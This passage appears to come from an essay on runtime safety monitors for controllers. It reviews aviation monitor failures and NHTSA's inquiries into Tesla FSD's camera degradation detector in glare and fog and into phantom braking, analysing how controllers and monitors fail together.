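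A pumping system that detected the lost connection and switched computers would have prevented the emergency, and an early warning to the crew probably would have too. The investigators recommended changing the logic so that the low-fuel warning could always reach the crew. Littlewood and Rushby would instead have monitored the distribution of fuel among the tanks, which would have looked wrong much earlier in the flight. The designers had accepted a serious risk of a missed warning to avoid false alarms, which Littlewood and Rushby point out would only have required the pilots to work through a standard checklist.

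The pumping computers and the warning logic were separate equipment, but both were based on the same mistaken idea of what makes a pumping computer healthy.

On 12 May 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 wrongly detected a fault while the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The monitor looked for faults in a data connection by checking whether the data were physically plausible, and its designers had treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible. The stalled aircraft, an Airbus A300, was in fact rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main instrument displays.

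The monitor did not cause the stalls, so a better monitor would not have prevented them, but it would have kept the pilots from losing their displays when they most needed them. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor worked exactly as its designers had specified, and they doubt that anyone could have built a much better one from the same data. They think the designers should have looked for another solution, such as a fault-tolerant connection or extra check digits to expose corrupted data.

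The limit of 40 degrees per second probably seemed safe because aircraft in normal flight never reach it. Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs to a neural network have a similar weakness, because emergencies are unfamiliar by definition. They may disconnect the controller just when the sudden change is hardest to handle.

Littlewood and Rushby also mention a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. The cause was a poor software routine for discarding false spikes in the measured angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Much of an Airbus's flight control software has a differently designed backup, but this routine had none. The weak point was the processing of sensor data on which everything else relied, as in Jackson and colleagues' criticism of Simplex.

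### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The investigation most relevant to learned controllers is still under way. It concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), the system in Tesla's customer cars that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened it in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) records that one car hit and killed a pedestrian and another crash caused an injury.

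Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and now relies only on cameras to perceive the road. During the change it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. This runtime monitor is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is no longer good enough and warn the driver, who is the fallback.

At first, NHTSA focused mainly on the controller. The 2024 document describes the problem as a failure of FSD's engineering controls to react appropriately to poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase in March 2026, instead describes the problem as the detector's failure to recognise degraded vision and warn the driver. By then, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, still with one death. It upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over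 self-driving crashes* describes as a necessary step before the agency can seek a recall.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detector either did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions where the detector missed the impairment or warned the driver too late. In each of these further crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

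The controller and the monitor failed together in the same conditions. A controller that detected the vehicle ahead could have braked. An early alert might also have been enough if the driver was ready to respond, but even an accurate alert one second before the crash gives a human driver too little time to react.

#### Shared cameras

Without radar for comparison, the detector has to judge the cameras' view from their own images. A white patch in an image can be evidence of glare, so the detector can still indicate that the view is poor, but it cannot reveal a lorry behind the glare, as a radar might.

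Low sun and mist are common and usually hide no obstacle, so a sensitive detector would raise many false alarms. A radar could avoid some of these by raising an alarm only when something was in the way. In Littlewood and Rushby's bound, the term for shared mechanisms covers glare that makes both the cameras and the detector fail.

The sun can dazzle the driver too, and drivers have to know that the car needs their help. In a July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

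#### Two proposed remedies

Tesla has worked on both the monitor and the controller. It began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. The detector's coverage can't be estimated from these figures, because the original system failed in all nine crashes and nobody has published how often either version warned a driver in time. When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it was concerned about the updated detector as well as the original.

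The remedy on the controller's side is better image processing. In April 2025 Tesla told investors that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the loss of vision that glare causes. This is presumably the use of raw light measurements that Musk has described, and the claim is plausible for some kinds of glare. But if light saturates part of the sensor, that part records no detail to recover. Fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the camera, and processing cannot fully restore the lost detail. Outsiders would need tests of the same scenes with and without the new processing to judge the claim, and Tesla has not published any.

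#### The information request

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks Tesla for data that could distinguish the controller's failures from the monitor's. For each crash in which FSD was active in the 15 seconds before impact, Tesla must supply the software version, the video, the number and type of visibility alerts, and the time between the last alert and the crash. It must also say whether the car had photon-counting and whether that would have helped.

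NHTSA wants to know how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. The agency also wants the detector's true and false alarms, its missed cases, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. The mention of training examples indicates that the detector is itself learned.

NHTSA asks whether Tesla changed the detector's thresholds because of photon-counting, which is a question about how the two routes interact. If engineers believe that the controller can now cope with glare, they have a reason to make the detector less sensitive and spare drivers needless alerts. That would be reasonable if they are right, but if they overestimate the improvement, cars would lose some of the monitor's protection without the controller improving enough to make up for it. NHTSA's question is not evidence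 that Tesla made the detector less sensitive for this reason.

The fallback to the driver may also have become weaker. In 2024 Tesla changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and what tests it did to see whether drivers notice the alert. Even a detector that recognised all fog might prevent few crashes if drivers overlooked the alert.

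The letter also lists fifteen public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether they overstate what the system can do. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" to a driver who asked about texting at the wheel. Such statements matter as much for monitoring as for marketing, because a driver who believes them has little reason to watch the road more closely in fog.

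NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public, and its title alone does not establish what Tesla's engineers concluded.

#### The state of the inquiry

The investigation covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla's reply to the letter was due by 12 August 2026, though an extension was possible. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese motoring column published on 5 December 2026, still described the inquiry as open. The column is a weak source, since an AI system compiled it from public information, but there has been no public sign of a recall, a closure or Tesla's answers. It also reports that version 15 of FSD, released in November, controls speed differently in bad weather. Slowing down in fog would improve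 the controller, because it gives more warning time with the same cameras.

The nine crashes cannot be turned into a rate. NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. In its letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode. The mileage would supply the missing denominator for a crash rate, but it would not show how often the detector or an alert driver prevented a crash.

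### Unexpected braking

Besides the Teslas that failed to brake for vehicles in glare, many others braked when nothing was in their way. NHTSA opened an inquiry into this "phantom braking" in February 2022, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). The inquiry eventually covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA closed it without a recall in a document dated 29 June 2026, which Reuters reported on 2 July in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

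Typically, a car at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, with nothing in its lane. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Slowing by 15 mph in two seconds requires a little more than half the deceleration of the emergency braking in the lorry example.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) attributes these events to the controller. The braking occurred only while Tesla's adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or FSD was driving. NHTSA distinguishes it from automatic emergency braking, which monitors the road whether or not those systems are on and sounds a warning when it acts. In the simple model, most of these events are therefore not false alarms from the monitor, and any of them that were dangerous count toward the controller error rate.

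NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) had defined the suspected defect more broadly, to include false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking as well as unrequested braking by the driving system. A monitor produces the warnings and emergency braking. The closing document does not give separate totals for these problems, so some of the complaints may have been about monitors.

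An October 2021 recall is a clearer case of a monitor's false alarm. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes a software update that sometimes broke the communication between two chips when a car woke from a low-power mode. The neural networks processing video on one chip then ran irregularly and produced wrong speeds for nearby vehicles, which could trigger collision warnings and emergency braking. Tesla received the first complaints the morning after the release. Within hours it cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. It restored older software on the others or turned off their collision warnings and emergency braking. Tesla released a corrected version a day later. The fault affected 11,704 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes.

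In these events, false data from neural networks caused the monitor to trigger emergency braking when the controller had made no error that required it. Switching the monitor off was probably the right response to random braking, but it left those cars without emergency braking until the repair arrived.

In the larger inquiry, NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates and identified no collisions. If the incidents were independent and reporting was complete, the rule of three would put the chance of a collision per incident below about one in 8,600. Neither condition is likely to hold, and the figure also depends on the drivers, who acted as monitors and corrected the controller's error. They typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars never came to a complete stop. A driverless car with the same fault would have nobody to press the pedal,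 and it might brake for longer.

Complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released updates to address the problem in early 2022, which may explain much of the decline. But NHTSA notes that complaints had risen around the time of the recall, the opening of the inquiry and media coverage, so the count partly reflects publicity. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated danger was low, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

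Both Tesla inquiries are connected to the company's removal of radar. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in the braking data was consistent with the switch to cameras alone in mid-2021. Drivers seem to have experienced more needless braking for a time after the switch, although Musk's argument that using one kind of sensor avoids conflicts between sensors implies they should have experienced less. This may be only because the early camera software was immature, which is consistent with the decline in complaints since then.

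NHTSA also connects the two inquiries in its July 2026 letter, which requires Tesla to provide information on every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking or slowdowns in poor visibility. For each update, Tesla must report the number of real hazards detected, real hazards missed and false alarms, and describe any trade-off it observed between detecting hazards and avoiding false alarms.
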